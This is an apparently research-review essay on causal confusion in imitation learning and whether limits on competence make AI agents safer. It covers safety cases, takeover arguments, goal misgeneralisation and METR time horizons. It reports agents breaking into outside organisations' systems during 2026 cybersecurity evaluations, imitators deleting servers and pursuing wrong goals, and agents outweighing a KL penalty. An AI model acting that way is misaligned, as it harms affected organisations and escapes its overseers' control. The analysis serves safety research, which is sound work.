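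The game with two levers shows why this works. Take 1,000 training games in which the agent happens to pull A first. A is the good lever in 500 of them and fails to pay in 100 of those. B is the good lever in the other 500, and A fails to pay in 400 of those. So when the first pull doesn't pay, the expert names A in 100 games and B in 400, and the agent learns to pull A next with probability 0.2, which matches the correct belief calculated earlier. In the expert's own recordings, the expert always pulls A again after A fails to pay.

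After training, the agent no longer needs the expert. It plays each new game with the same network and uses its own results to work out which lever is good.

Old recordings cannot replace the expert here. Suppose a recording begins with the expert pulling A, but the agent pulls B. The recording does not show what B would have paid in that game. The engineers cannot switch to a recording that begins with B either, because the expert pulled B only when B was the good lever. B pays 80% of the time in those recordings but would pay 20% of the time in this game. Ortega and colleagues note that the problem would remain even if the archive contained every possible sequence of moves. They regard learning such a policy from recordings alone as an open problem, and expect any solution to need assumptions about the hidden variable.

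An expert with access to the hidden variable is easiest to find in a simulator, where a program can read the variable directly. That program can then train a learner that has fewer inputs. Swamy and colleagues list self-driving cars and walking robots among the successes of this approach.

### When practice reveals the hidden variable

Swamy and colleagues found that on-policy training eliminated the abrupt switches between success and latching in their five-lever game. The learner matched the expert at every setting where the feedback carried any information about the good lever. It failed only when the feedback was false exactly half the time, a setting in which no method could have succeeded.

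Their theory also covers methods that don't need an expert on call. These use the demonstrations and practice to adjust the agent until its own runs match the expert's on a chosen set of statistics. For learners that question the expert, as in DAgger, they prove that the average long-run gap to the expert is at most the learner's remaining error late in a run multiplied by the performance lost while recovering from one mistake. For a learner trained only on recordings, the corresponding bound adds up the errors of the whole run, and they prove that in some problems the gap is that large.

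They then tested simulated robots that had to run at a speed chosen at random for each episode. The expert knew the speed. The learner controlling a Half-Cheetah saw only whether the robot was running too fast or too slowly, and the learner controlling a four-legged Ant did not see the target speed until step 200. A history of the last five steps should help in such a task, but it lowered the scores of plain imitators. Learners trained with DAgger showed no such sharp drop, and with enough time those with a history predicted the expert's actions better than those without. Swamy and colleagues trained each version only four times, but the result fits the theory that a history is safe to use once the learner has trained on histories it generated itself.

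Even on-policy training works only if the history reveals the hidden variable and early mistakes can be undone. The first condition is harder to meet in the broader problem that Shao and colleagues study, where the hidden variable can change during an episode, as a trader's private information or a customer's mood does. What the agent has learned about the variable may be out of date by the time it acts.

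### A padlock with five unknown switches

Douglas and colleagues tested retraining without an expert. In their game, a padlock has 15 switches and opens when all of them match a secret code. A player flips one switch per move. Ten of the correct settings are the same in every game, and the other five are chosen at random each time. The experts in the training data knew the whole code and opened every lock. A small network trained on their games could learn the ten fixed settings, but nothing in its input revealed the other five.

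In the recordings, the lock always opened once the expert had flipped the last switch, so the network predicted that its own guesses would open it too. Douglas and colleagues had the network play, labelled the games in which it missed the code as failures, and trained it on the results. They measured delusion as the KL divergence between the network's forecasts of whether the lock would open and the true chances. A forecast of 100% for an event with a 25% chance would score 1.386 nats.

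| Training | Delusion measure | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Expert games only | 1.386 | 16.3% |
| Expert games, then the network's own | 0.177 | 17.1% |
| Random play only | – | 0.05% |

Retraining removed most of the network's false confidence but raised the share of locks it opened by only 0.8 percentage points. From its own games, the network could learn that its guesses often fail, but not the code for the next game, since the code changes each time. It might still have learned to search, because a player who flips one switch at a time can try all 32 settings of five switches in 31 moves. Douglas and colleagues expect retraining to encourage this sort of trial and error, but such a small improvement is little evidence that it did.

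The change in confidence could still matter. An agent that expects to fail has a reason to ask for help or avoid a large bet, while the deluded stock trader had none. The expert games also helped, since the network that had seen only random play opened almost no locks. Douglas and colleagues suggest that learning most of a task from recordings is efficient if the delusion is removed afterwards, which takes less data.

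Their proof that retraining removes delusion assumes that, during retraining, the hidden variable varies independently of what the agent does. Suppose the ice-cream seller tests the free shorts only on sunny mornings. The person buys ice cream on 80% of them, so a model retrained on this trial will predict a purchase after shorts with an even higher probability than the original 73%. A well-informed supervisor can cause the same problem. If a human trader with inside knowledge approves only those of the agent's trades that will succeed, the new record will show a profit after every trade, just as the old one did.

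Retraining also needs the outcomes, not just the agent's output. Ortega and colleagues consider the case where a language model's text ends up on the web and in a later training set. Learning from it as if it were ordinary text would only confirm the model's delusions.

### Learning from its own wins

Douglas and colleagues used tic-tac-toe to study predictor-policy incoherence, in which an agent chooses actions as if it will later play like the average demonstrator. They trained a network on all 255,168 possible games, then had it choose the moves that a winning player would make. They recorded 10,000 games in which the network moved first against an opponent that moved at random, and trained the network on them. They did this twice and repeated the whole experiment four times. To estimate incoherence, they compared the network's move probabilities for a winning player with those for any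 player. In the scores below, a win counts as 1 and a draw as 0.5.

| | Score, moving first | Score, moving second | Incoherence, moving first | Incoherence, moving second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before retraining | 0.71 | 0.62 | 4.48 | 6.06 |
| After one round | 0.82 | 0.68 | 4.05 | 5.20 |
| After two rounds | 0.83 | 0.68 | 4.63 | 5.68 |

Nearly all the improvement came in the first round. It carried over to games in which the network moved second, although the retraining data contained no such games. Incoherence fell and then rose again, and in games where the network moved first, incoherence ended higher than it began. So incoherence did not track how well the network played. When the network chose moves without aiming to win, its score when moving first also rose, from 0.57 to 0.77. Some of the overall gain may therefore have come from copying better games.

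Douglas and colleagues prove that an agent retrained in this way approaches optimal play if the rounds continue forever. Each round keeps only the winning games and copies them exactly. The theorem assumes a game of fixed length with finitely many positions and moves, where the player sees the full position. The only reward is for a win at the end, and the probability of winning depends only on the last position and move. The original player must also have a nonzero chance of making each move in every position. Under these assumptions, incoherence disappears in the limit, but it may rise along the way, as it did in the experiment.

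In the three-round card game, the first agent trained to copy the random players' wins opens with a diamond one time in three. Its diamond openings now always win, and its heart openings win half the time. Retraining on only the wins therefore doubles the odds of a diamond opening each time. The probability of a diamond opening rises from 1/3 to 1/2, 2/3 and 4/5, and the share of games won rises from 2/3 to 3/4, 5/6 and 9/10.

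The requirement that every move has some chance is demanding in practice. If the game called for 20 diamonds in a row, random players would produce them about once in a million games. A batch of 10,000 games would almost certainly contain none, so the next network would have no example of the best plan to learn from. Retraining on wins strengthens what an agent already does occasionally, so it may not help with a plan that needs many unusual steps.

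### Adding a reward

Reinforcement learning can also use failures, because it scores whatever the agent does. *Imitation Is Not Enough* (Lu, Fu and colleagues, 2022), from the self-driving company Waymo, combined it with imitation, using more than 100,000 miles of driving in San Francisco, cut into ten-second segments. The training rewarded the car for driving like the recordings and penalised it for getting too close to other vehicles or the edge of the road. The reward and the penalty both guided the car in familiar situations, but in unfamiliar ones it relied mainly on the penalty.

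In the hardest scenes, the combined method collided or left the road over 38% less often than imitation alone. It also beat reinforcement learning alone, which produced swerving and abrupt acceleration. Its failure rate varied less between easier and harder scenes, with a standard deviation of 0.37 compared with 1.29 for imitation alone.

Lu and colleagues argue that a policy trained by acting can learn how its observations, actions and outcomes are causally related, which makes it less vulnerable to misleading correlations. Their results are compatible with this claim but do not test it separately. They also trained an imitator that practised in the simulator without the penalty, and its performance got substantially worse in the hard scenes, much as the plain imitator's did. This suggests that much of the benefit came from information about what counts as a crash. The other vehicles in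 the simulator replayed their recorded movements whatever the car did, so the car could not have learned how its driving affects other drivers.

*LLMs are Greedy Agents* (Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues, 2025) tested language models in a game much like the one with levers. Google's Gemma 2 models, with 2, 9 or 27 billion parameters, had 50 turns to choose among buttons with unknown payoffs.

The smallest model did something close to latching. When one button appeared repeatedly in the history it was given, it chose the most frequent button 96% of the time, even if that button gave low rewards. Schmied and colleagues liken this to the copycat problem and suspect that pretraining causes it. The largest model chose the most frequent button only 14% of the time, so increasing model size removed most of the habit before any reinforcement learning in the game.

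The largest model also tended to settle on the best button it had found so far and stop looking. Even when it reasoned in words before each choice, it tried only 65% of the buttons when there were ten and 45% when there were twenty. The models also made bad choices without holding false beliefs. Their reasoning about what to do was correct 87% of the time, but in 64% of those cases they still chose the greedy option.

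Schmied and colleagues then had the models write out their reasoning, choose a button and receive its payoff. Training made the reasoning and choices that led to higher payoffs more likely, while another term in the objective kept each model close to its original version. The models got better at exploring, which the padlock network barely learned to do, though their exploration was still not optimal. They also acted on their own reasoning more often. The game has no expert with private information, so these results do not show that reinforcement learning repairs confounded imitation.

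### Tasks that take people hours

A few years ago, people still disagreed about whether interaction could do the same for large models. *Why I think scaling laws will continue to drive progress* predicted that training on interaction with users and the world would produce further gains. Someone replied that reinforcement learning needs far more data than learning to predict text. Another reply called interaction one hypothesis among many, alongside synthetic data and longer reasoning.

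Developers have since built agents that combine pretraining on human text with extensive reinforcement learning, and these agents can complete long tasks. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI agents, measures this ability by estimating how long each task takes a human expert, then fitting a curve to each agent's successes and failures. The agent's 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts a 50% chance of success.

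The January update of METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026) gave a time horizon of 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in 2025. A correction in March lowered the figures for recent models by up to 20%. In May, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, with a horizon of at least 16 hours. The lower bound from May is more informative than the newer figures, because METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks and did not regard its June figures for GPT-5.6 Sol as robust.

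The measurements of long tasks are the least certain. The January set had 228 tasks, of which 31 would take a person eight hours or more. METR had timed people on only five of those and estimated the times for the other 26. Errors in those estimates could change the exact horizon, but would be unlikely to reduce it from hours to minutes.

These agents started as imitation learners, so any cap that confounded imitation puts on a pretrained model has not kept further-trained models to short tasks. It is unknown how much of this is due to interaction, because GPT-5 and Mythos Preview differ from GPT-4 in size, training data and use of reasoning as well as in reinforcement learning. Isolating the effect of interaction would require testing the same model before and after reinforcement learning, with the same tools and reasoning time. Even then, METR can only use tasks whose results it can score,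 and those are the tasks for which developers can most easily provide rewards. Long horizons on these tasks are weaker evidence about situations where nobody can check the outcome.

### Could competence jump?

The online post that introduced the shorts and ice cream example warns that if further training suddenly removed a model's confusion, the model could cope with a much wider range of situations and might become sharply more competent and general. Forecasts based on the confused model's performance would then be too low. One participant in the discussion of *Why I think scaling laws will continue to drive progress* likewise expects progress to stall on this problem and then return "with a vengeance" when someone solves it.

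A ten-round version of the card game shows how steady retraining could produce such a leap. After the first round of retraining, the agent opens with a diamond once in 257 games and wins 50% of the time. Each further round of retraining doubles the odds of a diamond, as before. The agent still wins only 53% of its games after the fifth round, but 75% after the ninth and 97% after the thirteenth. A tester who followed only the win rate would see almost no progress for several rounds and then a rapid rise.

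The experiments so far contain no clear case of this. In the padlock game, delusion fell almost eightfold, but accuracy hardly changed because the network still lacked the code. In tic-tac-toe, the score rose by 11 percentage points in one round and by only one in the next, so the larger gain came first rather than in a late surge. The kart driver improved quickly, but its new data came from an expert who told it what to do in the situations it had been getting wrong.

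METR's figures for large models show faster growth rather than a single jump. In its January data, the horizon had doubled about every 89 days since 2024, compared with about every 196 days since 2019. Growth sped up as developers were using more reinforcement learning, but they were also changing many other things.

*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* reports a more surprising result. It tests how well OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra does without writing out any reasoning. Its horizons are much shorter than METR's, which are measured differently. Before Astra, the researchers' median forecast was that such horizons could exceed 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. In September 2026 they put Astra's horizon at 8 minutes to an hour, probably between 15 and 40 minutes. Astra also did much better than earlier models on the causal-reasoning tasks in their set. That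 is at least the kind of surprise the warning describes. But the estimate is rough because Astra scored near the top of the scale, and Astra also improved on many kinds of puzzle unrelated to confounders.

There is also reason to expect repair to be gradual. The paper that gave the warning doubts that continued training always removes confusion. It argues that a model that keeps learning to predict new data in the same way as before may replace one misleading correlation with another that happens to work in the new setting. A model with thousands of separate confusions might lose them a few at a time, and only in the situations where it practises. Measuring delusion and competence together at intervals during a large model's reinforcement learning could show whether they change gradually or all at once. Without such measurements, a sudden improvement caused by the loss of confusion would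 be hard to distinguish from one caused by better data or a larger network.

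## Does a limit on competence make an agent safer?

A developer who fears a sudden gain in competence could withhold the further training that might cause it. The model would keep the confusion it picked up from its records, and the developer would rely on that confusion to prevent the worst outcomes. The optimistic reading gives a reason to expect this to work:

1. Imitation leaves an agent confused about the effects of its own actions.
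2. Large deliberate harm requires long plans that depend on those effects.
3. Therefore an agent built by imitation cannot carry out large deliberate harm.

The conclusion follows only if the agent is confused about the effects that the harmful plan depends on. An agent that is wrong about shorts and ice cream may still know what happens when it copies a file. The argument also covers only deliberate harm by the agent, not accidents or harm by people who use the agent for one part of their own plan.

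### Leaving the confusion in on purpose

Douglas and colleagues come closest to recommending a limit on competence. They observe that larger models do better on almost all tasks, although developers might want them to lack capabilities that invite harm or misuse. They propose training a model on data that give it mistaken beliefs, which might steer it towards plans its developers prefer, but they did not test this.

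Their card game gives some idea of how it might work. Suppose that playing 20 diamonds in a row stands for a harmful plan, and that an agent learns from a very long record of random players. Asked to win, it opens with a diamond with probability

(1/2²⁰) / (1/2²⁰ + 1/4) ≈ 1 in 262,000.

In this game, incoherence means the agent will almost certainly avoid starting the plan in a single run, but it can still carry the plan out. If it opens with a diamond, it will finish the sequence, as in the three-round game. We should expect about one completed plan over 262,000 runs, and a widely used product could reach that number quickly. Anyone who wants the plan carried out can also play the first diamond and let the agent do the rest.

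Delusion offers a different kind of protection, because a deluded agent may not try again after it fails. Suppose an agent has to guess a door code and treats its own guess as proof that it knew the code. It won't try a second one, so with 1,000 equally likely codes, it has a 1 in 1,000 chance of getting in. But if somebody restarts it 1,000 times with fresh guesses, it has a 63% chance of getting in at least once. A short program that checks whether the door is still shut, and prompts the agent for another code if it is, would do better still.

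The online commenter who classed causal confusion as mostly a matter of capabilities made one exception. A superintelligent system, the commenter said, might misunderstand something critical to human survival or wellbeing, such as consciousness, because it had no direct experience of it. The commenter added that people make such errors too, and gave leaded petrol as an example. The chemists and companies behind it were competent enough to sell it around the world.

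The reply that a confused system would hardly count as a general intelligence may be a sensible use of the term, but it makes the safety argument nearly circular. If we call an agent confused only when it lacks the understanding needed for dangerous plans, then confused agents can't carry out such plans by definition, and we still have to find out which agents are confused in that sense. And if the problem really is one of capability, solving it doesn't improve the agent's aims, so a developer who relied on the limit would have no other protection once it was gone.

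### What an agent must know to be robust

A theorem from causal inference supports part of the optimistic argument. In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) consider an agent that makes one decision in an environment it may see only in part. The agent's regret is how far its average reward falls below that of the best possible policy. They then consider changes to the environment that the agent is told about, such as fixing a variable at a certain value or reversing it. If the agent's regret stays low under every such change and every random mixture of changes, its decisions contain enough information to reconstruct an approximate causal model of everything that affects its reward. The model's errors shrink to zero as the regret does. The result holds for almost all environments, except those whose parameters happen to balance exactly.

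The diary from the half-sunny region shows why. Suppose an agent may bet each morning that the person will buy an ice cream. It wins one coin if they do and loses one if they don't, so it should bet whenever the chance of a purchase is above 0.5. On ordinary days, it can bet when it sees shorts (a chance of 0.73) and stay out when it doesn't (0.17). If the seller starts handing out shorts every morning, the chance drops to 0.45 and the agent should stop betting. If shorts caused the purchases, it should keep betting. So an agent that responds correctly to this change, and to others like it, must behave as if it knows which explanation is true.

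Mixtures of changes also reveal the probabilities. Suppose the agent can't see the person's clothes and is told that someone will either make the day sunny, with probability *q*, or stop the person from buying anything. The chance of a purchase is then 0.8*q*, so a perfect agent starts to bet when *q* passes 0.625, where that chance reaches 0.5. An observer who has never seen the diary but sees the agent switch at that point can calculate the chance of ice cream on a sunny day as 0.5 / 0.625 = 0.8. Richens and Everitt's proof uses such switching points to recover the whole model.

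An agent without a causal model must do badly under some change in its environment. An agent cannot learn this model if its training data do not determine it, as when an imitator's records omit a confounder. This is good support for the claim that causal confusion makes an agent perform worse.

We can't tell from the theorem where the agent will fail or how much harm it will do. The agent that bets based on clothes makes no avoidable mistake until someone hands out shorts, which may never happen. Regret also measures the agent's own lost payoff, not the harm to other people that matters here, so an agent could make less money than possible and still ruin its customers.

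The theorem also requires regret to stay low under every change to every relevant variable, which is an extreme condition. An agent that coped with only half of those changes would not meet it but might still be very capable. Richens and Everitt expect such an agent to have learned part of the causal model. If that part covered computer networks, the agent's ignorance of unrelated subjects would not protect anyone.

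Their proof leaves another gap in the optimistic argument because it covers only decisions that do not affect the environment, like a bet on someone else's purchase. They expect the result to extend to agents that change their environment, and *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (2026) cites a later paper on that extension.

### Long plans and short ones

A second theorem deals directly with the effects of an agent's actions. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, study an environment with a finite number of states, where each action leads from one state to another with a fixed probability. They give the agent goals made of up to *n* subgoals that it must reach in order. The agent may fall short of the best possible success rate on any goal by at most a fraction δ. They prove that anyone who can query the agent's choices can then recover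 each transition probability *P* with an error of at most

√( 2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

For a sense of scale, take the ice-cream promotion, where the true chance was 0.45 and the model's forecast was too high by 0.28. An agent that achieves at least half of the best possible success rate on all goals with up to 14 subgoals can't be that badly wrong, because the bound is just under 0.28. With 101 subgoals, the bound falls to 0.10. Even an agent with only a tenth of the best possible success rate would have to be accurate to within 0.22 at that length. (The theorem assumes that the agent sees the full state of its environment, so it does not strictly apply to a case with hidden weather.)

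The best available support for the premise about long plans is a result from Richens and colleagues. An agent that can pursue many different goals through many steps must have learned what its actions do, however its makers trained it. Richens and colleagues conclude that, in practice, general competence is at least as hard to achieve as an accurate model of the world, and they list confounding among the obstacles to such a model.

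However, the theorem doesn't cover all harmful plans. It applies to agents that succeed at a range of goals, since the proof relies on the agent's choices between alternatives. An agent that has memorised one long procedure from its training records can repeat it without a general model, provided that the world responds as it did in the records. The theorem doesn't cover short plans either. Richens and colleagues prove that an agent can be perfect at goals it must reach with its next action without its choices revealing anything about the transition probabilities. If a single command can delete a hospital's records, an agent doesn't need to be good at long plans to issue it.

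An agent also needs less than a full causal model to carry out long plans. Suppose two features of the environment always change together, and one causes the other. An agent can be optimal at every goal without knowing which is the cause, as long as it can predict how both will respond to its actions. Knowing which is the cause matters only when somebody alters the environment, so an agent could fail Richens and Everitt's test of robustness and still carry out long plans in an unaltered environment.

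Richens and colleagues also trained agents in a small artificial environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some of the goals, which breaks the theorem's assumption. The researchers could still recover a fairly accurate model of the environment from the agents' behaviour, and the model's average error fell as the agents learned to handle longer goals. A tester who saw only the failed goals could easily have underestimated how much these agents understood. The agents had learned from records of random actions rather than those of an expert with private information, so the experiment provides little evidence about how much an agent can learn from confounded records.

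### Safe because it copies well

Cohen and Hutter (2025) make an older and quite different case for the safety of imitation in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*. They argue that advanced imitators probably won't cause human extinction because they will be good at imitating humans. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few would accept its extinction if they did. An imitator that took control and let everyone die would therefore be easy to distinguish from a person, but training pushes imitators towards being indistinguishable from people.

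Most of Cohen and Hutter's paper answers six arguments against their view. One comes from David Krueger's *Imitation learning considered unsafe?* (2019), which argues that a competent imitator of human decisions should recover something like the planning process behind them. The worry is that "achieve this goal as well as possible" is a simpler rule to learn than "achieve it the way a human would", and that the best way to achieve many goals begins with taking control of everything. Cohen and Hutter reply that no human in the training data planned like that. A model clever enough to take over the world should be able to tell human planning from ruthless planning, and confusing the two would make it worse at predicting its data.

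History is weak evidence about what people would do with total power, since lack of opportunity may be the only reason nobody has seized it. The claim that few people would go on to accept extinction is more plausible, but it doesn't rule out an agent that faithfully copies a tyrant.

Hidden knowledge is a further difficulty because an imitator can match every probability in its records and still behave in ways the expert almost never did. In the game with two levers, the expert always pulls the good one, so the chance of ten pulls in a row without a coin is 0.2¹⁰, or about one in ten million. Half of the imitator's runs get stuck on the bad lever, where that chance is 0.8¹⁰, or about 0.11, so ten empty pulls happen in about one in 19 of all its runs.

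*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2022) offers a guarantee against this sort of divergence. If an event would have been unlikely with the demonstrator in charge, the paper puts an upper limit on its probability with the imitator in charge. But this imitator has two advantages over one trained on a fixed archive of confounded records. It can ask the demonstrator what to do while it learns, although it asks less and less often, and its demonstrator chooses actions based on past interactions with the environment, not on private information about which lever is good.

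Another of the six arguments describes something like an auto-suggestive delusion, in which a model treats its own recent output as evidence that it is in the middle of a story about an AI takeover, and continues the story. Cohen and Hutter answer that the output would not support this inference unless somebody deliberately started such a story. They add that even then, the human author whom the model imitates doesn't know how to take over the world, so the text will not contain a plan that works. This second answer relies on a limit on competence, but the limit comes from the people in the records, not from confusion. The first answer is less secure, because there is evidence that language models behave differently when their input includes their own mistakes.

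The belief that imitators are safe because they copy well is compatible with the belief that they are safe because they copy badly, if each applies to different situations. An agent behaves much as people do where it copies them accurately, and lacks the skill to do great damage where it doesn't. The problem arises when an agent copies a skill accurately but not the judgement that governed its use. Suppose an administrator looks after 100 servers, phones around to find the ten that nobody needs, and deletes those. An imitator that has learned to type the commands equally well, but not to make the phone calls, may delete ten servers at random, of which about nine will be in use.

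Better imitation strengthens Cohen and Hutter's argument and weakens the argument that limited competence makes an agent safer, while each new demonstration of causal confusion does the reverse. Someone who accepts both arguments should worry most about agents that are skilled enough to act effectively but still copy human restraint poorly.

Neither belief extends easily to the leading language models. Cohen and Hutter exclude agents trained by reinforcement learning and agents that plan over the long term, because their makers train them to be as competent as possible rather than as human-like as possible. They want regulators to restrict the spread of long-term planning agents. In *RL, but don’t do anything I wouldn’t do*, Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2025) describe all cutting-edge language models as reinforcement-learning agents that are penalized for departing from a purely predictive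 model. They argue that this penalty does not reliably control an advanced agent. Suppose the predictor gives an action a probability of one in a thousand. An agent that takes the action with certainty receives a penalty of ln 1000, or about 6.9, times a weight the developer chooses. If the action earns more reward than that, the agent does better by taking it.

### A limit that has to hold in use

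Developers and safety researchers can use a safety case to argue that a system is too weak to be dangerous. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) describes a safety case as a structured argument that a system is safe enough to deploy in a particular context. *Safety Cases* (2024) sets out four types of argument for such a case. One, the inability argument, is that the system could not cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting. For more powerful systems, a developer would have to argue that control measures would prevent a catastrophe, that the system behaves well despite being able to do harm, or that credible AI advisers judge it safe.

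*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) sketches an inability argument in more detail. The developer claims that the system could not cause serious harm even if it tried, and supports this by listing dangerous capabilities and giving evidence that the system has none of them. The paper offers the sketch only as an illustration and does not claim it would be sufficient, even for near-term systems. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024) provides a template for an inability argument about cyberattacks.

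Causal confusion could strengthen such a case by explaining why a system fails its tests. Without an explanation, a tester can't be sure whether the system lacks an ability or just needed a better prompt. But the explanation has to apply to the system that people will use, and tools can supply the missing variable. Without any retraining, an agent that looks up the weather will forecast ice cream at 0.8 on sunny days and 0.1 on others, and both figures stay correct when somebody else chooses the clothes. Further training can also weaken the confusion, as the padlock network showed, and if a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone with enough computing power can do that training.

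A limit on competence makes an agent safer only if it also applies to the tasks that could do harm, and it may not apply equally to all of them. An imitator can more easily make up for information that only the demonstrator had when feedback is quick and mistakes do little damage, as in much work on computers. A command usually returns a result or an error message within seconds, and an agent can often try again. Persuading a government or running a company over several years gives slower and more ambiguous feedback. If this is right, an agent's confusion may protect us less against cyberattacks than against schemes that depend on reading people's intentions over a long time. No experiment described so far compares the two kinds of task.

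A developer could measure an agent's delusion on the dangerous tasks themselves, with all its tools available. This would require much the same tests as an ordinary inability argument, and the argument for safety would depend mainly on their results. The theory of confounding adds a list of things to vary in those tests, such as whether the agent can access the missing information, whether it may retry, and whether a human takes the first step.

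The argument that limited competence makes an agent safer no longer holds for the most capable agents. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that their agents had broken into outside organisations' systems during cybersecurity evaluations. An intrusion usually takes several steps, each of which depends on the result of the one before, so these agents evidently understood the effects of their actions well enough in that setting, despite any confusion left over from pretraining.

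These agents had extensive training beyond imitation, so the intrusions do not refute the claim that a pure imitator would have failed. They show that the claim no longer covers the systems laboratories are most concerned about. Researchers could test the claim directly by running one model on a simulated network before and after this further training and counting the steps each version completes.

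## Are confused agents harder to predict, and does that make them more dangerous?

The researchers who introduced the shorts and ice cream example in an online post expected causal confusion to harm alignment more than capability. Of the things people hope larger models will do, they thought confusion was likely to prevent reasoning with human concepts, somewhat less likely to prevent understanding those concepts, and least likely to prevent performing at a high level. The result would be a very capable agent that understands the world differently from the people instructing it.

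On the optimistic reading, a confused agent loses competence. The researchers thought this loss might be smaller than it looks, because many powerful capabilities may not require a correct understanding of causes. For example, an agent running the whole ice-cream promotion could negotiate a good price for ten thousand pairs of shorts, deliver them on time and keep perfect accounts, yet sell no extra ice cream.

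One reader of the post asked for examples in which a hidden variable would cause a safety problem and not just poor performance. The reader could think only of examples that seemed harmless, such as the web address a text came from or the memory limits a programmer had to work within. The post reports no experiments, so evidence that agents competently pursue the wrong thing has to come from elsewhere.

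### The coin at the end of the level

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents to play CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In training, the coin was always at the far right. When the researchers moved it, the agents still got past the obstacles but generally ignored the coin and ran to the right-hand end. This is an example of goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue something other than what its training rewarded.

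Langosco and colleagues think an agent that fails but keeps its skills may be more dangerous than one that has lost them. An incompetent agent can only cause accidents, but a skilled one can use its abilities to bring about arbitrarily bad outcomes.

These agents learned by reinforcement rather than imitation, and they could see the coin, so the experiment can't show the effect of a missing confounder. But it does limit what we can expect from on-policy training, because the agents learned entirely from their own actions and still picked up a misleading correlation. This training corrects an error only if the agent encounters situations where the error matters, and in the training levels, running right always led to the coin. The closest match among imitation learners is the robots that reached for the wrong bowl when researchers swapped the camera angles.

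A CoinRun agent's next failure is easy to predict after someone has watched it run past a coin, and agents trained from different random seeds behaved the same way. Predicting the failure from the training levels alone is harder, because several goals fit them equally well. The agents might have learned to move right or to head for the tall wall at the end of each level, and Langosco and colleagues needed further experiments to favour the first explanation. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) describes the general problem that two goals can produce identical behaviour throughout training but different behaviour afterwards.

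Knowing how one agent generalised may not help predict how a similar one will. In another experiment, Langosco and colleagues rewarded an agent for reaching a yellow line in a maze, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It went to the gem 89% of the time, so colour mattered more than shape. But Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, found that shape usually mattered more than colour in their mazes, so a forecast of either result based on the other would have been wrong.

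Even so, the agents in the second study were mostly predictable. Brown and Young trained 108 agents to reach one object, or two different objects in succession, then tested each agent on 276 pairs of objects placed in mazes. For each agent, they used its choices in some of the pairs to score every object, then used the scores to predict which object it would choose more often in the remaining pairs. About 90% of these predictions were correct, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. They also built a model that predicts an agent's preferences from its training history, and it worked for kinds of training that they had not used to build it.

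A wrong goal can therefore make an agent fairly predictable. But Brown and Young could study many similar agents and had a short list of colours and shapes to consider. The developer of a large model has few comparable models and no such list.

Agents are less likely to learn the wrong goal if the correlation sometimes fails during training. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in 2% of training levels greatly improved the results. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), an agent learned to find coins anywhere after training with them spread over the rightmost fifth of each level. In both cases, someone first had to suspect that the coin's position mattered. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proposes training agents to reduce their worst shortfall across situations rather than their average shortfall, so that situations where the two goals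 diverge count even if they are rare. Agents trained this way were more robust, but some still pursued the wrong goal.

### Consistent errors and scattered ones

The CoinRun agents failed in much the same way each time. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked whether language models also fail consistently, or whether their failures vary from one attempt to the next. They collected at least 30 answers to each question from each model and divided the error into two parts:

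error = bias² + variance.

Bias measures how far a model's average answer is from the correct one, and variance measures how much its answers scatter around that average. Error-incoherence is the share of total error that comes from variance. At 0, the model makes the same mistake every time. At 1, all of its error comes from differences between attempts.

Suppose an agent has to write a program that passes a single test, and scores 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. If it passes with probability *p*, its bias² is (1 − *p*)² and its variance is *p*(1 − *p*). Its total error is 1 − *p*, so its error-incoherence is *p*.

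| Chance of passing | Bias² | Variance | Total error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.9 |
| 10% | 0.81 | 0.09 | 0.90 | 0.1 |

In the summer of 2025, the researchers tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family. The tasks included multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, repairs to real software, and questions about safety, such as whether a model would accept changes to its objectives. In a separate experiment, they trained small networks to copy the steps of a program that searches for the lowest point of a mathematical surface.

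In all of these settings, error-incoherence rose as models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Models usually reason for longer on harder questions, so Hägele and colleagues also compared attempts at the same question, splitting each model's attempts at the median amount of reasoning. The longer attempts were about as accurate as the shorter ones but considerably more incoherent. When they instead gave models a larger reasoning budget, error-incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4.

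Model size had mixed effects. Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors on easy questions and less consistent errors on the hardest ones, although the second trend was noisy. As the small networks that copied the search program grew, their bias fell much faster than their variance. They seem to have learned where the program was heading sooner than they learned to follow its steps reliably.

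Averaging several answers from o4-mini reduced the variance roughly in proportion to the number of answers but left the bias unchanged. If an error is half bias² and half variance, averaging ten answers lowers the error-incoherence from 0.5 to about 0.09. Hägele and colleagues point out that an agent acting in the world can seldom do this, because it usually can't reset the world between attempts.

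In the blog post that accompanies the paper, Hägele and colleagues describe their results as some evidence that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than like AI pursuing goals it wasn't trained to pursue. They imagine an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted reading French poetry, and the plant melts down. This partly supports both readings, since such confusion makes a long harmful plan less likely but doesn't make the agent safe.

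### What a share of the error leaves out

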